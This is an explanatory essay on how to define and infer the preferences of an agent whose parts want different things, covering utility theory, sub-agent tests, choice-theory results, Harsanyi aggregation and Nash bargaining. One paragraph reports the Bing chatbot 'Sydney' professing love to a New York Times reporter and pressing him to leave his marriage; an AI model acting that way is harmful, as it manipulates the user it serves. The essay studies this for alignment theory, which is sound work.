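# Finding the preferences of an agent whose parts want different things

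## What it means for an agent to have parts with different final aims

An agent, in the broad sense common in philosophy and economics, is anything whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of aims, such as a person, an animal, a company or perhaps a computer program. Most theories of choice give each agent a single set of aims, which describes many agents poorly. A parent may want to finish a book and also want to be at home with the children, and neither wish serves the other. A company may have a sales department and a safety department that judge success differently. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2024) gives states and their citizens as another example, and suggests that a trained AI system might also have such parts, with one tracking helpfulness to the user and another tracking harmlessness.

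A sub-agent, or part, is a component of a larger agent that one can usefully describe as having its own aims. The whole is the larger agent, whose behaviour an observer sees. Anyone who wants to serve or predict the whole needs to know what it prefers, but it is unclear what it means for the whole to prefer something when its parts prefer different things. This matters in practice to researchers in AI alignment, who try to build AI systems that do what people want, because a single person often wants conflicting things.

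Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite and compared it to a city with three classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) cites him and Bishop Butler as examples of a long tradition of likening conflict within a person to conflict among the citizens of a state. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. Economists use dual-self models, in which a person has a patient planner and an impulsive self that cares about the present, to explain why people pay to limit their own future choices.

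### Preferences and utility functions

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. These comparisons order the agent's options if they are complete and transitive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes these two conditions as a first sketch of rational preference. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. If it finds each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. Transitivity requires, for example, that if an agent finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, it also finds tea at least as good as water.

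The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. In this argument, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C, then B, then A again. She then has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

Completeness is easier to doubt. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Her preferences are then incomplete, meaning that they don't rank the two outcomes, even as equal. If she ranked them equal, a small bonus added to either one would make her choose it, but without a ranking she may still be unable to choose.

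Some economists define preferences by choices, which makes preferences almost automatically complete, since an agent facing two options has to do something. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice, and an agent may lack such a judgment. The dispute matters for divided agents because the whole can act even when its parts have agreed on nothing.

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can assign numbers to the options, with higher numbers for better ones. These numbers show only the order, so 10, 6 and 0 carry the same information as 3, 2 and 1. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. With three options, we can assign 10 to the best and 0 to the worst. We then offer the agent a choice between the middle option for certain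 and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If this happens when the best option has a 60 per cent chance, the middle option gets the number 6, because the gamble's probability-weighted average, called its expected utility, is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In this stronger sense, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number.

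The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary. Doubling every number, or adding 5 to each, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so one agent's numbers cannot be compared with another's. Two people could give identical answers to every lottery question about three holidays, even if one would be thrilled with the best of them and the other thinks all three are poor.

### Terminal values and Pareto improvements

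An agent wants some things only as a means to something else. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, describes someone who wants chocolate, so he wants to drive to the supermarket, so he wants his car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he no longer has that reason to want the keys. The keys had instrumental value, while the chocolate has terminal value if he wants it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) offers a way to find the end of such a chain, by asking what is good about each thing until the only answer left is that it just is good. That entry is about what is good rather than what an agent wants, but the chain of questions has the same structure in both cases.

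A disagreement is a conflict of final aims only if it would remain once both sides knew all the relevant facts. Suppose two departments both care only about profit but disagree about whether an advertising campaign will pay for itself. A good enough forecast would end their argument. The parent torn between the book and the children may already know every relevant fact.

In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, gives the example of a group sharing out a basket of fruit. If some members can swap apples for cherries so that somebody enjoys their share more and nobody enjoys theirs less, they should swap, and keep swapping until no such trade remains. The resulting arrangement is Pareto-optimal. The test never weighs one party's gain against another's loss, so it works even though their utility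 numbers are not comparable. However, it gives no guidance on changes that make anyone worse off.

### A toy model of a divided agent

Alignment researchers usually describe their problem as getting an AI to do what some other system, H, wants. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) object that H, whether a person or a group, is typically not aligned even with itself. In their simple model, H has parts with different goals, motivations or preferences, and it is useful to think of some of these parts as agents but not others. The parts share one model of the world, and an aggregation rule turns what they want into what H does.

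In a simple model of a single decision, the world model predicts what each available action would lead to, and each part values those outcomes according to its own aims. The aggregation rule takes these valuations and selects one action, which is all that an observer sees. The rule could be a vote, a bargain, a weighted sum, or a struggle in which the strongest impulse wins. Assuming a shared world model is a useful simplification because if all the parts expect the same consequences, any remaining disagreement is about values. In real agents, the parts may also differ in their beliefs.

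The smallest interesting case has two parts and three options.

| Option | Value to part A | Value to part B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | 10 |

The lottery method gives these numbers their meaning. Part A is indifferent between Y and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of X and a 40 per cent chance of Z. Part B is indifferent between Y and an even chance of X or Z. Both parts know what the options involve, and neither would change its ranking if it learned more facts. Each part alone is a textbook agent, with complete and transitive preferences and a utility function. The remaining question is what the whole agent prefers.

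Adding up the rows doesn't give a reliable answer, because the winner depends on the scale used for each part's numbers. Y totals 11 and the other two total 10 each, but doubling all of B's numbers makes Z the winner with 20, without changing what B wants.

### Three readings of "what the system wants"

Kulveit and Hadshar list several things that "what system H wants" could refer to: the output of the aggregation rule, what the individual parts want, or the output of a Pareto-optimal aggregation rule. These can differ, for example, if the agent in the table settles every disagreement by tossing a fair coin and letting the winning part have its favourite.

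If the system wants whatever its rule outputs, then this agent wants X half the time and Z half the time, and it never wants Y. This reading is similar to defining preferences by choices. An advantage is that it always gives an answer.

If an agent wants what its parts want, it has two opposite preference rankings. Someone who wanted to act on the agent's behalf would still have to decide what to do with them.

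On the Pareto-optimal reading, the agent would never toss a coin between X and Z. The toss is worth 5 to each part in expectation, while Y is worth 6 to A and 5 to B, so replacing the toss with Y is a Pareto improvement. But a rule that always picks X is also Pareto-optimal, because any move away from X makes A worse off. The same is true of Z and B. Pareto optimality therefore rules out the coin toss but none of the three options, so it doesn't show that the agent wanted Y all along.

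Kulveit and Hadshar apply the same reasoning to a real episode. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. One could judge whether Microsoft wanted this by looking at the company's instructions, as the output of its internal decision-making. For simplicity, they suppose that the instructions were to avoid illegal or offensive content, to be helpful and to be engaging, and they find it unclear how far the chatbot broke them. One could instead look at the parts of the company. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that part of Microsoft probably craved the attention the story brought, another part worried about bad publicity, and another cared only about shareholder value. These are guesses, but the argument requires only that the answer could depend on which way one interprets "what Microsoft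 wanted". If it could, an AI developer who never chooses an interpretation has not said what success would be.

### Agents that only look divided

Many agents seem to be at odds with themselves without having parts with different final aims. An architect choosing between building designs, for example, may care about cost, sustainability, beauty and fire safety, and rank the designs differently on each. Philosophers call her ranking on one aspect a partial preference, and her ranking on all aspects together a total preference. If she gives the aspects fixed weights, so that a certain gain in beauty is always worth a certain extra cost, then she has one utility function with several terms. No part of her is working for beauty at the expense of the other aspects, whereas a part with beauty as its own final aim would take more influence over her choices if it could.

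This distinction is easier to define than to observe, because a whole that always combines its parts with the same weights can make exactly the choices that the architect makes. People also may not have fixed weights to begin with. Robert Nozick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that deciding assigns weights to reasons and does not merely discover them.

Tastes that change over time can also look like inner conflict. Children drop their favourite pastimes for new ones, and feeding behaviour varies with blood sugar. Such an agent may have a single ranking at each moment, whereas parts A and B hold their opposed rankings at the same time. It is harder to classify a person who would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days over one in 50. A single agent who is less impatient about more distant rewards would choose this way, but so might a person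 made up of a patient part and an impatient one, and an observer cannot tell from these choices which is present. The philosopher Derek Parfit's view of the person makes the distinction even less clear. If a person is a succession of overlapping selves, then even a change of taste starts to look like a difference between agents, although the earlier and later selves never compete to decide the same act.

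Inconsistent choices can also be plain mistakes. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. A person who dislikes sugar will therefore choose between neighbours haphazardly, even though no part of her likes sugar. Such errors should become rare as the gap between the options grows, and an agent that notices one will usually want to reverse it. Neither is true of an agent that picks X on Monday and Z on Tuesday because a coin fell differently. X and Z are at opposite ends of both parts' rankings, so reversing either choice would please one part and displease the other.

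An observer who has set these cases aside could try to find the preferences of the agent in the table by inference, elicitation or extrapolation. Inference means working out its preferences from the choices it makes. Elicitation means asking it questions or offering it test choices. Extrapolation means working out what it would want if it knew more, thought for longer or settled its conflicts. The definitions don't guarantee that the three methods would agree, or that any of them would single out X, Y or Z.

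## When a part counts as an agent with values of its own

When an agent does something that doesn't serve its apparent goal, it may have made a mistake, or part of it may have wanted something else. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong devised a small example in which the two look the same from outside. The example came out of a conversation with another AI researcher, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had asked how to work out the goals of a hierarchical system such as a simplified company. Employees often act against the company's interests, so the company won't behave like a rational maximiser of shareholder value. Hadfield-Menell wondered whether someone could still infer from its behaviour and internal structure that shareholder value was its true goal. Armstrong objected that a system that began with one set of preferences can end up with parts that have others, and then there may be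 no single true goal to find.

### The robot that turns on the radio

The robot in Armstrong's example has to put a target object into storage, but another object is in the way. Its top-level planner gives the order to grip the target. A lower level determines that the obstacle must be moved first and passes the job of gripping it to a module further down. That module turns on a radio, the only step that doesn't help with the task, and then grips the obstacle. The robot clears the obstacle away, returns to the original order and stores the target.

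At least two programs would produce these movements. In one, the mistaken program, the module has a single goal, to grip the obstacle. Its list of plans contains two rules: turning on the radio leads to a grip, and so does closing the gripper. The radio rule is false, though Armstrong suggests that vibrations from the music may once have shaken the object loose. The module turns on the radio, detects that it still hasn't gripped the obstacle, and then closes the gripper.

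In the other, the enjoyment program, the module's goal is to have the obstacle in its grip and a variable called Enjoyment set to true. According to its rules, turning on the radio leads to enjoyment and closing the gripper leads to a grip. Armstrong regards turning on the radio here as a deliberate and rational move rather than a mistake, made by a sub-agent whose preferences differ from those of the rest of the robot. Someone who saw only this one run could not tell which program the robot had, but a programmer could tell by reading a few lines of code.

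The code shows what the module wants, but Armstrong thinks it leaves the goal of the whole robot underspecified. With the enjoyment program, the robot's goal might be to store the target, to have the radio on, or some mixture of the two. The same structure could describe a worker who follows a manager's instructions and likes music, or a brain module whose urges the rest of the brain doesn't endorse. Judging from outside, Armstrong would give the module's goal more weight the more the module resembled an independent being, and the more its Enjoyment variable resembled real enjoyment. The robot's own meta-preferences could also decide the question. If another module reviewed the robot's performance and kept recommending the removal of the enjoyment goal, storage would be the main goal and enjoyment would count as noise. Meta-preferences may also protect a secondary goal, as when a company's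 legal and human resources departments protect decent working conditions that add nothing to shareholder value. Armstrong holds that without meta-preferences of some kind, many of the possible answers are equally valid.

In a companion piece, *Preferences in subpieces of hierarchical systems*, Armstrong sets sub-agents aside and asks how to tell what job a piece of a program has. Variable names are evidence if they correspond to things in the world. Structure is also evidence. If a loop keeps running plans until some condition comes true, the loop's purpose is probably to bring about that condition. But the code near a module can mislead. Suppose a planner proposes to turn on the radio and then grip the obstacle, which works but takes an extra step. The planner is doing its job badly if a higher level of the program penalizes extra steps, but well if a higher level has playing the radio as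 a goal, even though nothing in the planner's own instructions refers to music. In the second case, playing music is a goal of the whole program, and the planner only carries it out.

### Tests for a part's own terminal value

Comparing these programs gives some tests for whether a part has a terminal value of its own. The simplest is to look inside the part for a separate goal variable, which records a condition the part works to bring about other than the task the whole gave it. The enjoyment program has one and the mistaken program doesn't. A separate goal is weak evidence by itself, because the designer of a hierarchical system may have added it to serve the whole.

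Another test is to block the usual means and see whether the part tries new ones. If we unplug the radio, the mistaken program closes the gripper and stops, since it has met its only goal. The enjoyment program, as Armstrong wrote it, would keep looping because Enjoyment is still false. With a longer list of plans, the module might switch on some other source of music. We could also start the robot with the obstacle already in its grip. Only the enjoyment program would then turn on the radio.

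*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general version of this test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses only 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. Going right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left, but one that simply turns right will not. We can apply this test to a part by changing one link at a time. If the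 robot's use of the radio depends on whether music helps it grip things, the radio is a means, but if it depends on whether music brings enjoyment, the module has an aim of its own.

A third test is whether the part keeps acting once it has the information that its action does nothing for the whole. The mistaken program stops playing music when we delete its false rule, while the enjoyment program has no false rule to delete. The wish for car keys in Yudkowsky's chocolate example would fail this test, because it ends when the person learns that the chocolate is gone.

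Familiar cases give different patterns of results.

| Part | Separate goal? | New means when blocked? | Persists when it doesn't serve the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee-jerk reflex | No | No | Yes |
| Habit of driving to an old office | No | No | For a while |
| Sales department | Yes, its sales target | Yes | Often |
| Hunger | Yes, being full | Yes | Yes |

The knee-jerk reflex shows why persistence isn't enough. A patient's leg kicks when the doctor taps below the knee, even if the patient knows the kick is pointless. But if someone holds the leg down, the reflex has no other way to achieve anything. Similarly, a thermostat isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would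 do this. By the same reasoning, any goal-directedness in the reflex belongs mostly to evolution.

A habit can look purposeful. An employee whose firm has moved may drive to the old office on Monday, but if she finds the road closed, she will probably stop, remember the move and drive to the new one. If she were aiming to reach the old office, she would look for another route.

The sales department passes the test for having values of its own if it responds to a ban on discounts by offering free delivery, and keeps pushing sales after the accountants have shown that the extra orders lose money. But if the staff change course as soon as management ties bonuses to profit, they were pursuing sales only for the pay. The department had sales as a final aim only while the old bonus scheme lasted, so the result depends on whether we are testing the department or its staff.

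Hunger passes the tests most clearly. A dieter who knows that a snack will spoil her plans may still want it, and may go to the shop if the fridge is empty. But hunger relies on the same memory and reasoning that she used to plan the diet. This isn't a problem in Kulveit and Hadshar's model, where the parts share one model of the world, but it would be under a stricter criterion that *Notes on Compositional Agency* attributes to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He requires a sub-agent to have situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. A sales department can do this, but hunger probably can't, and neither can the robot's gripping module. The notes contrast this with the biologist Michael Levin's view that no strict line separates agents from non-agents, so an agent consists of parts with slightly less agency than itself.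 If Levin is right, the tests measure how much agency a part has, with no definite point at which it qualifies as an agent.

### The objection that anything can be described as sub-agents

These tests are easy to run on a robot whose code anyone can read, but observers usually infer the parts of a person or company from behaviour. A sceptic can object that this inference is too easy, because if several agents can account for any pattern of choices, calling a person divided adds nothing to calling her inconsistent.

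Choice theory makes this objection precise. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider someone who picks one option from every possible menu drawn from a set of N options. A single ordering explains all these choices if and only if they satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that an option chosen from one menu must also be chosen from any subset of that menu that contains it. For choices that violate this condition, Kalai and colleagues allow several orderings and require only that each choice be the best available option according to at least one of them.

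They prove that N − 1 orderings are always enough. They pick any option b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu, and for each of the N − 1 other options, they set up an ordering with that option first and b second. When the person chooses something other than b, the ordering that starts with the chosen option explains her choice. When she chooses b, the menu must lack at least one option, and b is the best available option in the ordering that starts with a missing one.

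Two orderings can explain any pattern of choices among three options X, Y and Z. Suppose an agent picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and picks Y when all three are available. Each of these choices is the best available option under one of the orderings Y–X–Z and Z–X–Y. Neither ordering is part A's ranking, X–Y–Z, or part B's, Z–Y–X. There are 24 possible patterns of choice across these four menus. One ordering is enough to explain 6 of them, and two orderings explain the other 18. Finding two orderings that fit an agent's choices is therefore no evidence that it has two parts.

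Explaining choices with only a few orderings is more informative when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues show that, as the number of options N grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 orderings shrinks towards zero. If two orderings explain someone's choices from every menu drawn from thirty dishes, those choices are unusually regular. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of orderings that explains the choices, and regard the explanation as less meaningful the larger that number is. A later paper, *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022), describes the model as non-testable without a limit on the number of orderings.

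The smallest number of orderings needed to explain an agent's choices isn't a count of its parts. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when a restaurant offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Explaining her choices takes two orderings, yet she may want only a good dinner and treat the frog's legs as a sign of how good the other dishes are. Someone who always picks the second-cheapest wine because he thinks the cheapest is undrinkable would need ten orderings for a list of 1,000 wines.

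The clearest example is a voter who arranges candidates from left to right and always picks the one in the middle. With 10,000 candidates, the method needs more than 9,400 orderings to explain these choices. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two fixed, directly opposed rationales, which the voter tries to balance every time, may explain them better. Parts A and B are such a pair, and Y is the compromise between them. The method can't find them because it explains each choice with a single ordering, and neither A nor B ranks Y first.

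Other models let every self influence every choice. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) study rules that combine the preferences of several selves into a decision. Such a rule must be able to treat the selves' utilities differently on different menus, since adding up the same numbers every time would produce a single ordering. Ambrus and Rozen find that even a researcher who knows the rule exactly typically can't derive testable predictions from it without restricting the number of selves. *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008), an earlier version of the paper, states that a finite number of selves can rationalise any choice function under any rule in the class it considers.

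The number of selves that guarantees a fit rises in proportion to the number of violations of the independence condition. The 2012 working paper *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* shows that, under an additional assumption called scale-invariance, at most five selves ("reasons") are generally enough for each violation ("mistake"). Ten violations could then call for as many as fifty selves, and few people would accept that someone's mind really contains that many. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. That information would have to come from something other than the choices themselves.

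### Looking inside and intervening

How serious the objection is depends on what a claim about sub-agents means. On a descriptive reading, a system has sub-agents if it is useful to describe it that way. Kulveit takes roughly this view in *Hierarchical Agency*, although he says he has no satisfactory answer yet. He asks whether it helps to take the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This often helps with a corporation, whereas a crowd in a shopping mall is probably easier to predict from the behaviour of the individual shoppers.

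Requiring a description to be useful would exclude one with fifty selves. Without that requirement, the descriptive reading is very permissive. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), which examines when one can interpret a machine as acting in a partly hidden world, finds that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation of this kind, although its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

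On a mechanistic reading, a claim about sub-agents describes what happens inside the system. The claim can be false even if it fits every choice the agent makes, so the results from choice theory don't apply to it. Anyone who wants to reward or edit one part of an agent needs this reading, because there is nothing in the agent to edit if the preference ordering exists only in an observer's description.

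One way to test a mechanistic claim about an agent is to examine its internals. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that scans all the connections in a human brain and calculates the preferences embedded in it. It might find one general-purpose optimiser with a single utility function, or several optimisers with different utility functions that negotiate with each other. Wentworth thinks neither picture is complete but bets that the second is much closer to the truth. Nobody can run this test yet, so his bet is a prediction about people rather than evidence.

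Finding separate components wouldn't be enough either. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms specialised for jobs such as floating, stinging and digesting, but they cooperate so closely that the colony can pass for a single jellyfish. Dissection would reveal the organisms, but it wouldn't show that any of them had a final aim that conflicted with the others'. Reading goals from a mechanism is also harder than the robot's code makes it look. Armstrong points out that naming a variable Enjoyment doesn't make it stand for enjoyment, and that a system with poorly grounded variables may be compatible with several goals.

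Interventions avoid some of this difficulty because we don't need to know what the variables mean to use them. They also reveal more than passive observation. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt to a wider pipe, but a definition that considers only what a system actually does might still classify it as an agent trying to stop the water. Testing with interventions mainly requires that the system have a chance to learn about the change, since even a firm that wants profit will keep its old prices until it hears that its customers have changed.

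Suppose an agent picks Y whenever it can, and X over Z. It might have a single ranking (Y, then X, then Z), or it might be compromising between part A, which most wants X, and part B, which most wants Z. No list of its choices can show which is true. If it is compromising, and we could temporarily silence whatever we took to be part B, the agent should switch to X. Silencing A instead should make it switch to Z. If the agent has only one ranking and no such parts, there is no reason to expect both changes.

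## Combining the parts by weighted sum or by bargaining

An agent that switches to X when we silence part B, and to Z when we silence part A, must have some way of combining what the two parts want. Economists have long studied how a society could combine its members' preferences, and much of their work carries over to the parts of a single agent. The central result is John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which shows that a society that meets a few conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities (Harsanyi, 1955, *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*). The proof depends only on the structure of the members' preferences, so we can apply it to parts as well as people.

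### The premises and the proof

Applied to parts and a whole, the theorem has four premises:

- Each part maximises expected utility.
- The whole maximises expected utility.
- The parts and the whole agree on how probable each outcome is.
- The whole respects unanimity. If every part finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the whole, and if at least one part also prefers it, the whole prefers it too.

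A prospect is either a certain outcome or a gamble over several. An agent maximises expected utility if its preferences over prospects satisfy four axioms, which are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse, so no outcome is infinitely good or bad. Independence means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers any gamble with a chance of X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.

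*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the weighted sum from a few gambles over fruit. The same method works on parts A and B. A values X at 10, Y at 6 and Z at 0, while B values X at 0, Y at 5 and Z at 10. The method needs one more outcome, N, worth 0 to both parts, such as a deadlock in which the agent does nothing. We then compare two gambles.

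| Gamble | Chances | Expected value to A | Expected value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% Y, 50% N | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| H | 30% X, 25% Z, 45% N | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 |

Each part is indifferent between G and H, so by unanimity the whole is indifferent too. Since the whole maximises expected utility and uses the same probabilities, its expected utilities for G and H are equal. If U is the whole's utility function and we set U(N) = 0, then 0.5 × U(Y) = 0.3 × U(X) + 0.25 × U(Z). Doubling both sides gives U(Y) = 0.6 × U(X) + 0.5 × U(Z).

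The 0.6 is A's value for Y as a fraction of its value for X, and the 0.5 is B's value for Y as a fraction of its value for Z. If we write U(X) as 10a and U(Z) as 10b, then U(Y) = 6a + 5b, which is a weighted sum of the two parts' utilities, with a as the weight of part A and b as the weight of part B. The same steps work for any other outcome. Unanimity lets us replace an outcome that affects both parts with a gamble over outcomes that each benefit only one of them, and the expected-utility formula then adds up the results.

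Both weights must be positive. Part A prefers X to N and part B ranks them equal, so the whole has to prefer X to N, and A's weight, a, must be greater than zero. The same reasoning applies to B's weight, b. In 1955 Harsanyi assumed only that the whole is indifferent whenever all its parts are. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, weights can then be zero or negative, so even an agent that did the opposite of whatever part B wanted would satisfy his original premises.

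His proof also relied on an assumption that he didn't state until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one individual can occur together with any outcome for another. In our example, this assumption lets us bring in N. An agent may never face such a deadlock, but it can still have preferences about one. Other economists have proved the theorem without this assumption, although the weights may then not be unique. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) dropped the completeness axiom in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*.

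### The scale problem

With a weight of one half for each part, X scores 5, Y scores 5.5 and Z scores 5, so the whole picks Y. As with the plain totals earlier, doubling B's numbers makes Z win, although B's preferences haven't changed. Z now scores 10, Y scores 8 and X scores 5. Z also wins if we keep B's original numbers and give B twice the weight of A. Mononen writes in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Harsanyi's result has long been criticized because nobody can separate an individual's weight from the scale of that individual's utility. Giving the parts equal weights therefore has no meaning until someone has chosen the scales.

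The choice of scale matters a great deal. On the original scales, the whole picks Y only if A has between 5/11 and 5/9 of the total weight, or roughly 45 to 56 per cent. Above that range it picks X, and below it Z. An observer acting for this agent would have to compare the two parts quite precisely to know that Y was the right choice.

The theorem doesn't help with this comparison, because it assumes that the whole already has preferences. We could calculate the whole's weights on any scales we liked if we knew how it ranked every gamble over X, Y, Z and N, but if we know only what the parts want, any pair of positive weights is consistent with the premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a philosophical debate about this in which John Broome held that the theorem presupposes comparisons between individuals, and Richard Jeffrey held that we can derive them from a social ranking we judge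 to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with a third view, that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies such comparisons. Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfies the premises must act as if they made these comparisons. He also argued that the weights could rest on facts or on value judgments, depending on how much we know about the individuals.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the numbers may not measure what we want to add up. Part B gives Y the number 5 because it is indifferent between Y and an even chance of X or Z. Y may be exactly halfway between the two for B, or it may be worse than that and B dislikes gambling. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total is the same as if one had 10 and the other had 0. But their utilities add up to about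 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one, so a rule that adds utilities favours equality.

A common way to fix the scales is to give every part a 0 for its worst option and a 1 for its best. Economists call the resulting rule relative utilitarianism. Y wins in our example, with 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 against 1 each for X and Z. But the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add an option V, worth 0 to A and −10 to B. B's range is now twice as wide, so its rescaled values become 0.5 for X, 0.75 for Y and 1 for Z. The totals are 1.5 for X, 1.35 for Y, 1 for Z and 0 for V. Adding V makes the whole switch from Y to X, even though it would never choose V.

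Other proposals rely on a natural unit. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive is the same amount for everyone. On this approach, a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement in their circumstances. One could instead measure something physical, such as hormone levels or how fast certain neurons fire, but the same physical change may affect well-being differently in different circumstances. These units also suit people better than parts, since it is unclear what the smallest perceptible increase in happiness would be for a sales department or a component of a neural network.

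### Nash bargaining

John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, published in 1950, doesn't require a common scale. It starts from a fallback point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. For each possible agreement, we multiply together the parties' gains over their fallbacks, then choose the agreement with the largest product.

If parts A and B fall back on the deadlock N, the products are 10 × 0 = 0 for X, 6 × 5 = 30 for Y and 0 × 10 = 0 for Z. Doubling B's numbers changes them to 0, 60 and 0. Y wins both times, because a change of scale multiplies every product by the same amount. Adding a constant to B's numbers also makes no difference, since it raises the fallback as much as the options. Y also beats every gamble over the three options.

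But someone has to supply the fallback point. If part A controls the agent whenever the two disagree, the fallback is X, and the outcome is also X because any other option would leave A worse off. If B is in control, both are Z. If the agent tosses a fair coin when its parts disagree, the fallback is worth 5 to each part. Y then gives A a gain of 1 and B no gain, so the product of their gains is zero. The parts could raise the product by agreeing on a gamble with an 11-in-12 chance of Y and a 1-in-12 chance of Z, which would give A about 5.5 and B about 5.4.

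*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, discusses this problem for two parties, such as countries or companies, that want to build an AI system together. In his account, each party has a "best alternative to negotiated agreement" and will reject a policy that gives it less. Two companies may each be able to build their own system, so we can at least estimate their alternatives. A dieter's hunger has no such alternative, because it can't exist apart from her. To find the fallback for a person's drives, we would have to know what she does when her drives conflict and no compromise is found, and she may freeze on one occasion and give in to the strongest drive on another.

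For a single decision, bargaining can give the same result as maximising a weighted sum. Critch proves that if two parties can randomise between policies, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. He counts a policy as Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both parties. The Nash bargain is always Pareto-optimal in this sense, so it maximises the weighted sum for some pair of weights. But those weights can change when the options or the fallback change, whereas a whole that satisfied Harsanyi's premises would use the same weights for every decision.

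### The case against independence

Bargaining also leads to a preference that no expected-utility maximiser can have. Suppose Y is no longer available and N is still the fallback. X and Z both have a product of 0. A fair coin toss between them gives each part an expected value of 5, for a product of 25, so the bargainers strictly prefer the toss to either outcome. For an expected-utility maximiser, the toss is worth the average of X and Z, which is never more than the better of the two. The independence axiom rules out the bargainers' preference because it implies that if X and Z are equally good, replacing X with Z half the time makes no difference.

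But many people find the toss fairer, and the economist Peter Diamond used this intuition against Harsanyi in 1967. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant goes further and rejects independence as a requirement of rationality. Under his alternative, "geometric rationality", an agent spreads probability over several utility functions and maximises a geometric average of their expected values, which is closely related to Nash's product. He acknowledges in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* that such an agent sometimes prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results. He defends this by arguing that rational agents should be able to commit to values such as fairness through agreements they made earlier, or even ones they would have made.

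Defenders of independence reply that we should describe the outcomes more fully. "Z after a fair toss" and "Z because B always gets its way" are different outcomes, so an agent can prefer one to the other without violating the axiom. This keeps independence, but it gives up Harsanyi's unanimity premise if the parts care only about X and Z themselves. Part B gets what it wants in both cases and part A doesn't, so each part is indifferent between the two outcomes. A whole that prefers the fair toss therefore values fair procedures for their own sake, although none of its parts does.

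Richard Ngo gave a simpler argument against weighted sums in 2025. In his example, Alice and Bob both maximise expected utility, and each one's utility is proportional to how much cake they get. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, no choice of weights makes it prefer an even split. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cake, so the smallest incentive could make it take everything from one and give it to the other.

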